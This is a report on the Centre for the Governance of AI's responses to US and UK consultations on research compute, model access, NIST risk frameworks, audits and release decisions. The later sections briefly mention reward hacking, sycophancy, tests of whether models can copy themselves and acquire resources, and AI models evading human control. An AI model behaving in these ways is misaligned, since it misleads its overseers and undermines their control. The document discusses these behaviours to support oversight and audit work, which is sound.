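# Submissions by the Centre for the Governance of AI to government consultations

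## Which consultations GovAI answered, and whose views the answers express

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation in London that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute to succeed two smaller research groups at Yale and Oxford. It became independent of the university in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it. GovAI says it focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, though its researchers also work on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

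In 2024 GovAI separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had been its fiscal sponsor. It is now a US charity with a UK subsidiary, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The UK office moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. By the end of that year GovAI had 40 full-time staff and was spending $11.9 million a year, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the donors. Much of its work is research papers and fellowships for people entering the field, but its researchers also answer public consultations.

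### How a consultation works

In a consultation, a public body publishes a draft or describes a policy problem, usually with a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone may respond, including companies, universities, campaign groups and private citizens. When a US agency wants views before it writes a rule, standard or plan, it issues a request for information (RFI) or a request for comment. In the United Kingdom, government departments run consultations and calls for evidence, and parliamentary committees invite written evidence to their inquiries and normally publish it.

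What a response contains depends largely on the questions set, so it may omit a subject simply because nobody asked about it. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, asked for comments on the initial draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, answered the agency's questions in order: whether the draft covered AI risks properly, whether it was flexible enough to last, whether it fitted other standards, and what it lacked. They said little about the fit with other standards, replying that it was too early for a final evaluation.

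Respondents can have little time to prepare a submission. In *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements*, the law firm Freshfields (2024) described a proposed US rule that would require developers of advanced AI models and large computing clusters to report to the government. The public had 30 days to comment, from 11 September to 11 October 2024.

Nobody who answers an RFI is entitled to a reply. The agency may adopt a suggestion, ignore it, or arrive at the same idea independently, and it seldom explains which happened. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it generally must consider the comments and address the significant ones when it issues the final rule, but it can still reject them all. UK departments usually publish one document that addresses the responses collectively, such as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the Secretary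 of State for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament in February 2024.

Agencies sometimes publish a second draft for comment, which gives outsiders slightly more evidence about the effect of earlier comments. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, 2024) commented on NIST's first draft of guidance against the misuse of powerful models. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published an updated draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and invited comments again. Anyone can compare the two drafts to see what changed. But several respondents often ask for the same change, so even a revision that closely matches a comment does not show whose comment influenced the agency, or whether any did.

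### The terms the submissions use

A *foundation model* is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One example is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) define the narrower term *frontier AI model* as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm to public safety and global security. A model may therefore qualify before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. They acknowledge that a binding law would need a much more precise definition, and that the set of models at the frontier changes over time. In July 2023 they were thinking mainly of the next generation of models, which would be trained with substantially more computing power than any before them.

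*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Developers had found that models became predictably more capable with more compute, data and parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). Compute is therefore a rough stand-in for capability that an authority can measure from outside.

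An *API* (application programming interface) is a connection through which people use a model that someone else hosts. They send inputs and receive outputs without holding a copy of the model. The host can cut off a user who abuses the service, but a developer who has released the model for download cannot, because there is no way to recall the copies.

The 2024 submissions to NIST use another label, *dual-use foundation model*, from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) quote the order's definition, which includes a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. The 2023 frontier definition has no minimum size. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* covers only dual-use foundation models, since NIST's assignments came from the order.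 The two classes overlap heavily, but a small model with dangerous abilities could meet the frontier definition without being a dual-use foundation model, so a recommendation about one class does not automatically apply to the other.

### The submissions from 2022 to 2024

The table draws on three partial lists: the policy-advice sections of GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) and its annual report for 2024, and the reading list at the end of Schuett and colleagues' response on national priorities.

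| Date | Body addressed | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2022 | NIST | Schuett and Anderljung | Initial draft of the AI Risk Management Framework |
| 30 June 2022 | Task force for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), US | Heim and Anderljung | Interim report on a programme to give researchers computing power, data and models |
| August 2022 | Future of Compute Review, UK | Heim and Anderljung | Call for evidence on the country's computing needs |
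| 2023 | Future of Compute Review, UK | Whittlestone and others | Joint response to the review |
| 2023 | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control authority | Heim and Anderljung | Export rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips and chip-making equipment |
| June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), US | Thornton, Schuett, Anderljung and Heim | AI accountability |
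| 7 July 2023 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Schuett, Anderljung, Heim and Seger | National priorities for AI |
| 2023 | OSTP | Stafford | Testing advanced models for potential autocratic misuse |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST | Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung | NIST's tasks under the 2023 executive order |
| May 2024 | NIST | Murray, Schuett, Manning, Chan, Koessler and Anderljung | Draft profile on generative AI |
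| 2024 | NIST | Schuett, Williams, Buhl, Chan and Anderljung | First draft of guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) |
| September–October 2024 | BIS | Manning and Anderljung | Proposed reporting rule for advanced models and computing clusters |

The 2023 joint response to the Future of Compute Review differs from the other submissions because it criticises a finished review, as its subtitle, "A missed opportunity to lead in compute governance", shows. Heim and Anderljung's August 2022 paper, by contrast, was evidence for the reviewers to use.

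The comment on the chip export rule is the hardest to assess. Schuett and colleagues cite it with a note that a confidential version is available on request, so a reader of the public version cannot tell how much of the argument is missing.

Two other documents that GovAI files under policy advice do not belong in the table. Anton Korinek's statement on the workforce was testimony to a US Senate forum. A paper by Lennart Heim and Janet Egan is about access to controlled chips through cloud services, and its title doesn't mention a consultation.

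These lists are incomplete. GovAI mentions the comments on export controls in the text of its 2023 report but omits them from the list of outputs at the back. Neither annual list includes any written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee or any submission to an EU body, but because of that omission, their absence is only weak evidence that researchers sent none.

GovAI dropped the policy-advice heading for 2025 and lists no consultation responses among that year's outputs. A web search also found no GovAI response to the 2025 request for comments on the US AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy. GovAI may still have responded to consultations in 2025 or 2026.

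GovAI's people kept advising governments by other means, as they had for years alongside the consultations. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI seconded staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2024, GovAI joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency. Weeks later, three GovAI researchers answered NIST's request under the executive order. If NIST later did something those researchers had proposed, the written submission is only one of several ways the proposal could have reached the agency.

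### Whose views these are

The comments of April 2022 appear to give GovAI's institutional position, since their pages bear the header "Submission by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)" and the cover has no disclaimer. The cover of the OSTP response of July 2023 also describes it as a response by the Centre, but at the foot of the same page Schuett and colleagues state that the views are their own and "do not represent the views of GovAI". The NIST submissions of February and May 2024 include the same sentence. In its annual report for 2024, GovAI stated that the recommendations in its whole policy-advice list reflect the views of individual researchers and not those of the organisation.

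Despite the disclaimer, both NIST and GovAI have described responses as GovAI's. NIST posted the February 2024 response under a file name that gives "GovAI" as the respondent. In its account of 2023, GovAI wrote that "we" had provided advice on export controls, national priorities and AI accountability, although the response on national priorities expressly gave only its authors' views.

"GovAI recommends" is usually the wrong phrase for anything written from July 2023 onwards. Of the two OSTP responses of 2023, for example, four researchers wrote one, and Eoghan Stafford alone wrote the other, on a different theme. GovAI lists both without presenting either as its official answer. "Four GovAI researchers recommended" is clumsier but accurate. The affiliation is still relevant, since GovAI employed or hosted most of these people and reports the submissions among its outputs.

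Few people were involved in these submissions. Anderljung is a named author of at least ten of the twelve in the table, Jonas Schuett of six and Lennart Heim of five. A proposal from 2022 that reappears in 2024 therefore mostly shows that the same people still held the same opinion, not that a second group had reached it. But Anderljung headed GovAI's policy work for most of this time, so the submissions are more than the private views of junior staff, despite their disclaimers.

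A short attribution can also leave out the authors' doubts. In the overview of the OSTP response, Schuett and colleagues say without qualification that frontier developers "should be required" to do five things. In the body, they introduce the same five by saying it is still unclear which specific requirements a regulatory regime should contain. Someone who read only the overview and wrote that GovAI demands five legal duties would misattribute the claim and overstate it.

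### Submissions as digests of research

Most of what the researchers told governments came from work they had already done. The reading list at the end of the OSTP response has seventeen entries, grouped under the response's three main topics: frontier AI regulation, compute governance, and AI and democracy. Five entries are earlier submissions, including those to NIST, NTIA and the NAIRR task force. The other twelve are research papers, reports and one blog post. Elizabeth Seger is the first author of all three entries on democracy, which suggests how the four divided the work.

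Schuett and colleagues took their definition of a frontier AI model from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by twenty-four authors, of whom only Anderljung and Schuett also signed the OSTP response. They opened their section on regulation by referring to the paper, and they also relied on it for the scope of the rules and the list of duties. They cited it as still forthcoming, along with three other entries on the reading list.

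This helps an official with a few pages to read and a deadline, who can turn to the longer argument if a recommendation looks promising. But the footnotes give less independent support than their number suggests. Where the authors cite their own earlier submission, which summarised their own paper, the case still rests on whatever evidence was in the paper.

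## Research access to AI models and publicly funded computing power

By 2022 few universities could afford to train a leading AI model. The compute used to train such models had doubled about every six months since 2012, and every system that had set a new compute record since 2016 came from a private laboratory. Congress had told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic science, to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The resource would give academics datasets, some of them from government, and compute, either on its own machines or as credits to spend with cloud companies.

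In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a 2022 GovAI blog post, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that the plan left out access to large models that others had already trained, which academics would increasingly need. More compute would not replace that access, because a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-3 is biased has to examine GPT-3 itself, even if a grant is large enough to train a similar model.

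The post made three recommendations. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), submitted to the task force that June, repeated them mostly in the same words and added a fourth about who should get large amounts of compute.

### How the platform would work

The three authors wanted NAIRR to offer *structured access*, an idea Shevlane had set out separately. Under this approach, a model's host lets people use or study the model under controls, usually through an API, without giving them a copy of it.

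NAIRR would start by building a platform with a single API for models hosted on its own machines and models hosted by developers who wanted to keep control of them. Researchers would need more than prompting, so the platform should also support fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) and comparisons between models. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that downloaded models usually give researchers more flexibility. They thought better APIs could narrow the difference, for instance by letting outsiders analyse a model's internals remotely without receiving its weights (its learned parameters).

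Researchers could then use their NAIRR compute budgets to run these models, even when another organisation hosted them. Without that rule, an academic with a generous public allocation would still need separate money to pay OpenAI.

The authors expected obtaining the models to be the hardest part, and suggested different incentives for different owners. NAIRR could expect academics who trained a model on its compute to share it through the platform. It could offer government agencies compute or data in exchange for access to their models, and the government might make access mandatory for high-stakes systems that needed outside scrutiny. Companies could receive payment, along with strong cybersecurity to protect their intellectual property. The public might also believe companies' safety claims more readily once outsiders had checked them. The authors suggested starting with academics as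 a proof of concept, because they would share more willingly than companies.

To limit misuse, NAIRR would give researchers easy access to most models but require them to apply for the riskier ones. It could restrict how they query or modify certain models, and it would monitor use for suspicious patterns, such as large volumes of political text. Someone would have to review the alerts, since a scholar studying propaganda would presumably trigger them too.

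Parts of this design came from a 2021 report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which had suggested tiered access to NAIRR datasets and made a similar proposal for obtaining data from government agencies. Anderljung and colleagues extended both ideas to models. The main worry with a sensitive dataset is that it exposes private information, whereas the worry with a model is what a user can make it do, so their platform had to monitor usage as well as vet applicants.

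### Why they expected research to move to APIs

Anderljung and colleagues predicted that a growing share of important research would rely on pre-trained models available only through APIs. They gave five reasons:

1. Training a leading model from scratch costs too much for small budgets. The post put the compute for PaLM, a Google language model, at $9 million to $17 million, and the June submission raised the upper figure to $23 million.
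2. Research on an existing model is cheap by comparison.
3. Developers have strong incentives to keep their models to themselves, since it is harder to charge for a copy or to prevent its misuse.
4. Running a large model takes engineering skill and hardware that academics and students often lack, so an API is easier for them.
5. Academics may increasingly choose to scrutinise models. Many of them care more about why a system works than about building an impressive one, and they tend to be warier of the profit motive than people in industry.

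Of these five factors, only the developers' incentives support the word "only" in the forecast. The other four would draw academics towards existing models or convenient hosting even if the weights could also be downloaded. The evidence in 2022 was at most suggestive. Dozens of papers had used the GPT-3 API since OpenAI announced it in June 2020, but those who made the forecast thought the field was still far from the situation they described.

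### What a paper costs

The claim that such research is cheap rests mainly on one worked example, a 2021 paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The authors guessed that it had needed fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and had received 10,000 replies of the same length. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for its largest model:

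10,000 × (20 + 20) = 400,000 tokens

400,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.06 = $24

They rounded this up to $100 to be safe. About 4,700 people a year were finishing AI doctorates at US universities, after an average of four years, so roughly 19,000 students were enrolled at any time. Giving each of them five papers' worth of access would cost 19,000 × 5 × $100, or $9.5 million. By the authors' estimate, DeepMind had spent about that much on compute to train one language model, Gopher. At the unrounded $24, the total would be $2.3 million.

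The gap is so wide that errors in the guesses hardly matter. But the example uses a study that sends short prompts and reads short replies, which is close to the cheapest research anyone can do on a language model. Fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $120 per million tokens, which is still modest, but researchers who want to probe a model's internals may need to run it themselves. The example shows that the budget for one training run could let every AI doctoral student in the country do some work on a leading model, but not that API credits could replace compute for the rest of the field.

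### Tiered access to compute

In June 2022, Heim and Anderljung added a recommendation that a project's duties should increase with its compute. It was aimed at researchers who would train their own models on publicly funded computers. The task force's interim report, published that May, had proposed careful protection for sensitive data, but Heim and Anderljung thought it did too little about the risks of AI systems built with NAIRR's resources.

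A small project would face few requirements or none. Its researchers might have to describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would make spot checks. A large project might have to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary, go through an extended review and adopt a policy on publication and use. NAIRR could also require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Or it could let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they find. The submission lists these as options for the task force to consider, without stating a preferred combination.

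Compute was a proxy for impact because it tracks capability, and more capable models have more uses, both good and bad. Data matters too, but there was no agreed measure of its quality, whereas NAIRR would know how much compute it was granting. Heim and Anderljung did not want to rely on a project's stated purpose, because purposes change. Someone can use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances, and even the developers of a general-purpose model may struggle to predict what it will be able to do.

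They admitted that setting the thresholds would be difficult. As a starting point, they suggested a fraction of the compute, measured in FLOP, used in the final training run of a state-of-the-art system. Developers commonly report that number, but it leaves out the experiments before the final run, so it is only a lower bound on the total compute used. The thresholds would probably have to differ by field, since the best protein-folding models need far less compute than the best language models.

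A threshold set relative to the leading training run rises as frontier compute grows. If the top tier began at a tenth of the leading run's compute, and frontier compute doubled every six months, a project just over the threshold would amount to a fortieth of the leading run a year later. A team repeating the project then would face lighter requirements, even though the model would have the same capabilities. A fixed number of FLOP would avoid that problem but would cover more ordinary projects as compute became cheaper.

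The compute proxy also misses some dangerous projects. Heim and Anderljung said that health care and biometric identification might need stricter rules regardless of the amount of compute used. Their drug-discovery example adds to the problem, because a specialised scientific model can be hazardous while using far less compute than a large language model.

The compute tiers are also in tension with the rest of the submission. If the forecast was right, most academics would soon be adapting powerful models that someone else had trained, which takes very little compute. Such projects would fall into the lowest tier however capable the model was. Any further oversight would have to come from the controls on the API, which would not apply to a model downloaded from elsewhere.

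### The same advice in the United Kingdom

Five weeks later, Heim and Anderljung (2022) sent similar advice to a British review of the country's computing needs. Their submission, *Future of Compute Review*, again recommended structured access and, if the review favoured a public compute fund, compute tiers. They also asked, without settling the question, whether the government should give researchers compute at all rather than money. Researchers given money could divide it between staff, data and machines, and might choose better than a central planner. However, university purchasing rules can make compute hard to buy, and a national buyer might negotiate lower prices.

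In their British evidence, the authors put more weight on outside scrutiny. The proposed API could, for example, let researchers examine systems that public bodies use to identify suspected tax fraud. The authors also wondered whether social media companies could open their recommendation algorithms to similar experiments. Their remaining recommendation was to work with allies to secure the supply of semiconductors.

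The final report of the UK's Future of Compute Review recommended an AI Research Resource for the UK. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, welcomed this and noted that several of them had supported the idea in their evidence. They criticised the review for including almost nothing on how to make sure people used compute responsibly. It had one short paragraph acknowledging that compute-intensive AI posed new risks, with no practical recommendation.

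The submission made four suggestions for the government to explore. Two concerned the new computing resource, which would require evidence of responsible use or outside review before granting larger amounts of compute, and would offer API access to frontier models as well as hardware. The other two went beyond public research. AI companies would report very large training runs, and compute providers would check the identity of their biggest customers.

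They argued for API access more sharply than the 2022 submissions had. They said that one purpose of a national computing resource is to let academics scrutinise the world's leading models, and that access to those models would achieve this more directly than machines for training new ones. This seems right where the aim is scrutiny. One of the five signatories, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI, a likely seller of such access.

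The UK later ran an AI Research Resource. According to techUK, a trade association for technology companies, the government promised in its subsequent compute roadmap a new allocation model that favours national research and innovation priorities, with a share for the AI Security Institute. That model would rank projects by how useful they are to the country rather than by how much harm they might do.

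### What NAIRR became

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a plan that would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Its chapter on resources covers data, software, testbeds, training and computing, including a supercomputer able to train models with a trillion parameters. The chapter does not include a platform for querying hosted models. It describes models mainly as files that users could download from a repository without spending credits.

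The plan's approach to compute is less similar to the GovAI submission than it appears. The task force wanted tougher review for larger requests, but the extra scrutiny concerned merit and need. For a start-up request, worth about $1,000, a researcher would fill in a simple form and get an answer from staff in under two weeks. For anything larger, a panel of peers would meet quarterly to assess full proposals, including their funding and their estimates of the compute required. The task force also proposed an ethics board, annual training for every user, and criteria for judging proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It did not make these ethical safeguards stricter as compute increased. Heim and Anderljung had suggested that large projects adhere to the NIST framework, but the task force asked only that NAIRR's operator "consider" it when writing policies.

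The NAIRR Task Force considered public responses to two requests for information, and GovAI responded to the second. But the resemblance is poor evidence that GovAI influenced the Task Force, because sorting requests for computing power by size is an obvious way to ration it.

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, and this came closer to the proposal on models. In a fact sheet, NSF explained that researchers could get open models directly from the pilot's website but had to apply for API access to certain others. The partners' contributions, as NSF lists them, included:

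- access to Anthropic's Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change
- up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions
- $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud, which also hosts OpenAI models
- collaboration with researchers studying Meta's Llama models

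Several companies joined within two years, some on a very small scale, although Anderljung and colleagues had thought companies would be especially hard to persuade. The companies donated the access, often for a purpose fixed in advance, which is much narrower than a NAIRR budget that a researcher could spend on any outside model. NSF's list also does not include the single shared API that Anderljung and colleagues had sketched. University support staff were still advertising the arrangement in 2026. UCR Research Computing's guide *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, updated that February, mentions API credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

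The pilot used size classes like those in the 2023 plan, not compute tiers in Heim and Anderljung's sense. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes capped start-up requests, awarded within two weeks on a short description, and full-scale requests, which needed a three-page proposal. The instructions for one NAIRR Pilot call list six criteria for reviewers: fit with the theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the resources, the team's experience, and the estimated demand for computing and data. The criteria do not include the harm a finished model might do, though Dillon (2024) reported that the first call sought research projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

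By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, and NSF was setting up an operations center to turn it into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center and will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The task force had budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for its equivalent, on top of $2.25 billion for the resources themselves. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), ruled out using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, so the programme still depends on what federal agencies and companies contribute.

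AI models are now an established part of the programme. Bruch lists seven tasks for the center, which include integrating models with computing, data and software but not reviewing the safety of large projects.

### Open models and the API-only forecast

The 2022 proposal and the task force's plan differ most on how to share models trained at public expense. Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to host such models behind an API, so that academics could share them without releasing them to everyone. The task force favoured open source for products developed with federal money, with exceptions for certain small businesses and protected data, but not for models that others could misuse.

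Releasing model weights openly had a good precedent in software. Companies released TensorFlow and PyTorch, the tools on which much AI research runs, when they could have kept them proprietary, and this helped the whole field. Researchers who have a model's weights can also inspect and alter any part of it, and can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a host may change or withdraw the model in the meantime. Having the weights also makes researchers more independent, because a company that donates API access for particular projects has a say in who studies its product and for what purpose.

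The argument against releasing models freely is that nobody can recall them afterwards. For a sufficiently dangerous model, that probably outweighs the benefits to research. The argument is much weaker for the ordinary models that most academics would train on publicly funded computing power, and the proposed system of tiers could have allowed their unrestricted release.

Researchers still need public help when a model's weights are open. In their British evidence, Heim and Anderljung pointed to BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. It needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a suitable machine had cost over $199,000 at its release. A university without that hardware could download BLOOM but not run it. This is a reason to fund hosting, but a public body can host an open model as easily as a closed one.

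The forecast has been right about the strongest models, which in December 2026 are still available only through services that their developers control, for roughly the commercial and safety reasons that the authors gave. It has been poor for less capable models. Developers have continued to publish the weights of powerful models, and the best of these, which now come from China, are only some months behind the leaders. An academic who wants to study how a capable language model works can download one far stronger than GPT-3, the model in the 2022 cost example. API access still matters for anyone who needs to examine the systems that most people use, or the newest abilities before open models acquire them.

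## Risk management standards, model testing and outside scrutiny

In June 2022, Heim and Anderljung suggested that large projects on publicly funded computers follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was still a draft. NIST published the finished version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. It defines the risk of an event as a combination of how likely the event is and how bad its consequences would be.

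The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities. Map covers working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the system at all. Each function breaks down into outcomes, such as being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, within whatever law applies to it.

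### Five recommendations on the 2022 draft

In April 2022, Schuett and Anderljung told NIST that the most important thing missing from its first draft was catastrophic risk to society. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) had called for attention to the combined risk from unlikely events with severe consequences, and to the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. NIST left that passage out of the draft, and Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to restore it. They argued that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is improbable, and said that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already included "catastrophic" on its scale of impacts.

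They also wanted a separate category for intentional harm by authorised users (misuse) and unauthorised users (abuse). The draft mentioned adversarial use only under security and resilience. A separate category would push organisations to anticipate what malicious outsiders might do, such as using a language model to create fake news.

Schuett and Anderljung also recommended a guiding principle of alignment with human values and intentions. AI systems often maximise their reward in ways their designers did not intend, and they hoped that official recognition of the problem would encourage work on it. They admitted that organisations would find it easier to align a system with the intentions of its users or operators than with human values.

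They argued for internal audit because organisations might adopt the framework as a box-ticking exercise, especially for improbable risks. The draft encouraged organisations to check whether the framework was helping them but did not explain how, and many already had an internal audit department that could do the checking. They also asked NIST to commit to frequent updates, for example "every two years and as appropriate", because AI risks were changing quickly.

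| Recommendation | What AI RMF 1.0 contains | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on catastrophic risks | An instruction to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, but not the concept paper's passage | Partly |
| A category for misuse and abuse | No category, but a mention of "abuse or misuse" under security and resilience | Barely |
| A principle of alignment | No such principle among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | No |
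| An internal audit function | Regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers, but no audit function | Partly |
| Frequent updates | Regular reviews, with a formal one by 2028, and frequent updates to an online companion, the Playbook | Partly |

NIST kept the draft's wording on misuse, which refers to "unexpected or adversarial use", and added four words in brackets. The assessors in the final text are a weak substitute for internal audit, because they review how an organisation measures the risks of its AI systems, and no one is responsible for checking whether the organisation follows the framework.

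Other groups besides GovAI raised catastrophic risk. Researchers at UC Berkeley had already advised NIST to cover novel or low-probability events with severe consequences for society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, had welcomed the passage that NIST then dropped (Aguirre, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper*). Later, in comments on the second draft, the Federation of American Scientists praised wording that recognised both high- and low-probability risks, and that wording remains in version 1.0. Any of these groups could have influenced the change, or NIST's staff could have made it unprompted.

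In 2023, NIST did not adopt two smaller suggestions that would have taken almost no effort. One was to mention incident databases as evidence of how often harms occur. The other was to consider, when ranking risks, whether people can choose not to be affected by a system.

### Audits and the 2023 response to NTIA

Alignment came up again in June 2023, after NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) invited views on how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. According to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), the agency received roughly 1,447 comments.

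In *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) wanted NIST's definition of robustness to include cases where a system has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Their example was sycophancy, where developers want truthful answers but the model learns to give answers the developers like.

Most of their response was about audits of foundation models. They argued that a company's own checks are necessary, but that its interests can differ from the public's and it may lack the range of expertise to assess everything a general-purpose model could do. Outside audits faced three obstacles: few people were qualified to do them, auditors often could not get enough access, and there were no established criteria.

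Thornton and colleagues proposed that auditors pay particular attention to dangerous capabilities, alignment and truthfulness. They recommended that auditors use standard benchmarks where these exist and otherwise try to provoke harmful behaviour, as the Alignment Research Center did when it tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources. Failing to provoke such behaviour is some evidence of safety but no guarantee. Where auditors do not know what to look for, they need more open-ended research.

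They argued that, for an audit to be independent, the company should not have exclusive control over whether it happens, who carries it out, what it covers, what information the auditors see, or what they publish. To discourage lazy audits, several auditors could examine the same company and compare their findings. France already requires two firms to audit the accounts of listed companies. Assigning several auditors to each company would be difficult, though, given the shortage of auditors they had just described.

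The response recommended that government immediately support standards and fund secure ways for auditors to examine models, and soon introduce mandatory third-party audits, before and after release, and a power to block releases or pause training. It described the period just before release as the most important time for an audit, because a model's abilities are fairly clear by then and the developer can still delay the release.

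They supported mandatory audits with a survey by GovAI researchers, in which 98% of AI governance experts favoured third-party audits of models. This is good evidence that the idea was popular among respondents, but it doesn't show that audits would catch dangerous models.

### Two checks before a release

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NIST to write guidance on testing and a generative AI companion to the framework. In February 2024, Jonas Schuett, Leonie Koessler and Markus Anderljung sent NIST the GovAI response on these tasks. They wanted the strictest measures to apply only to models with the greatest impact, and suggested estimating impact roughly from training compute and the number of people affected.

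Developers of dual-use foundation models should publish a safety policy explaining how they will avoid unacceptable risks, so that outsiders can criticise it and hold them to it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, which the three authors called insufficient but a step in the right direction. Developers should also write threat models, detailed accounts of how a severe harm could occur. These should cover at least cyberattacks, AI models that evade human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should probably also distinguish between attackers, since a lone individual and a state have very different resources.

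Developers should test a model at several points during development as well as before release. The tests should include red-teaming by people inside and outside the company, including experts in fields such as biological weapons. After release, developers should watch for misuse and unexpected abilities, and report safety incidents to the authorities. In severe cases they may have to return to an earlier version of the model or suspend the service, so they should warn customers in advance and make sure that users such as operators of critical infrastructure have a fallback.

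The central idea in the response is that a developer should apply two checks to any high-stakes decision. For a release, this could work as follows:

1. Before testing, the developer writes down which results would signal danger and which safeguards each result would require.
2. It tests the model. If a result calls for safeguards that are not in place, the release stops.
3. If the model passes, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of particular events, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. It also estimates the factors behind them, such as the chance that someone steals the model.
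4. It compares the estimate with a limit that it set in advance, and releases the model only if the estimate is below the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic already used versions of the first check. Under its policy at the time, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower. Such rules are clear and depend on things developers control. But a developer can follow all its rules without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the rules may miss some risks. They also do little to help developers decide where to spend a limited safety budget. The risk estimate is meant to address these problems, and it can show that a rule is too strict or too lax.

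The combination of rules and risk limits comes from other dangerous industries. Nuclear plant operators must follow many specific rules and also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year. The example given for AI was a developer that would release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%.

That limit is ambiguous. Suppose the chance of an attack were 1% a year without the model. If 0.1% means percentage points, the limit allows the chance to rise to 1.1%. If it means a relative increase, the limit allows a rise only to 1.001%. The first reading seems more natural, and if the period is also a year, it is 100 times looser than the nuclear limit. The total risk also depends on the number of models. Ten models that each independently added 0.1 percentage points would together add about one percentage point,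 even if every developer kept to its limit. Limiting the total would require an industry-wide limit, which a single company cannot set.

### Can anyone estimate these risks?

The three authors conceded that the estimates were difficult to make, that methods were still being developed, and that the connection between a model's test results and real-world harm was not yet clear. They still expected the estimates to be informative. For a simple method, they pointed to the UK's National Risk Register, which places each risk within a range of likelihoods and a range of impacts. A more elaborate option was the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers.

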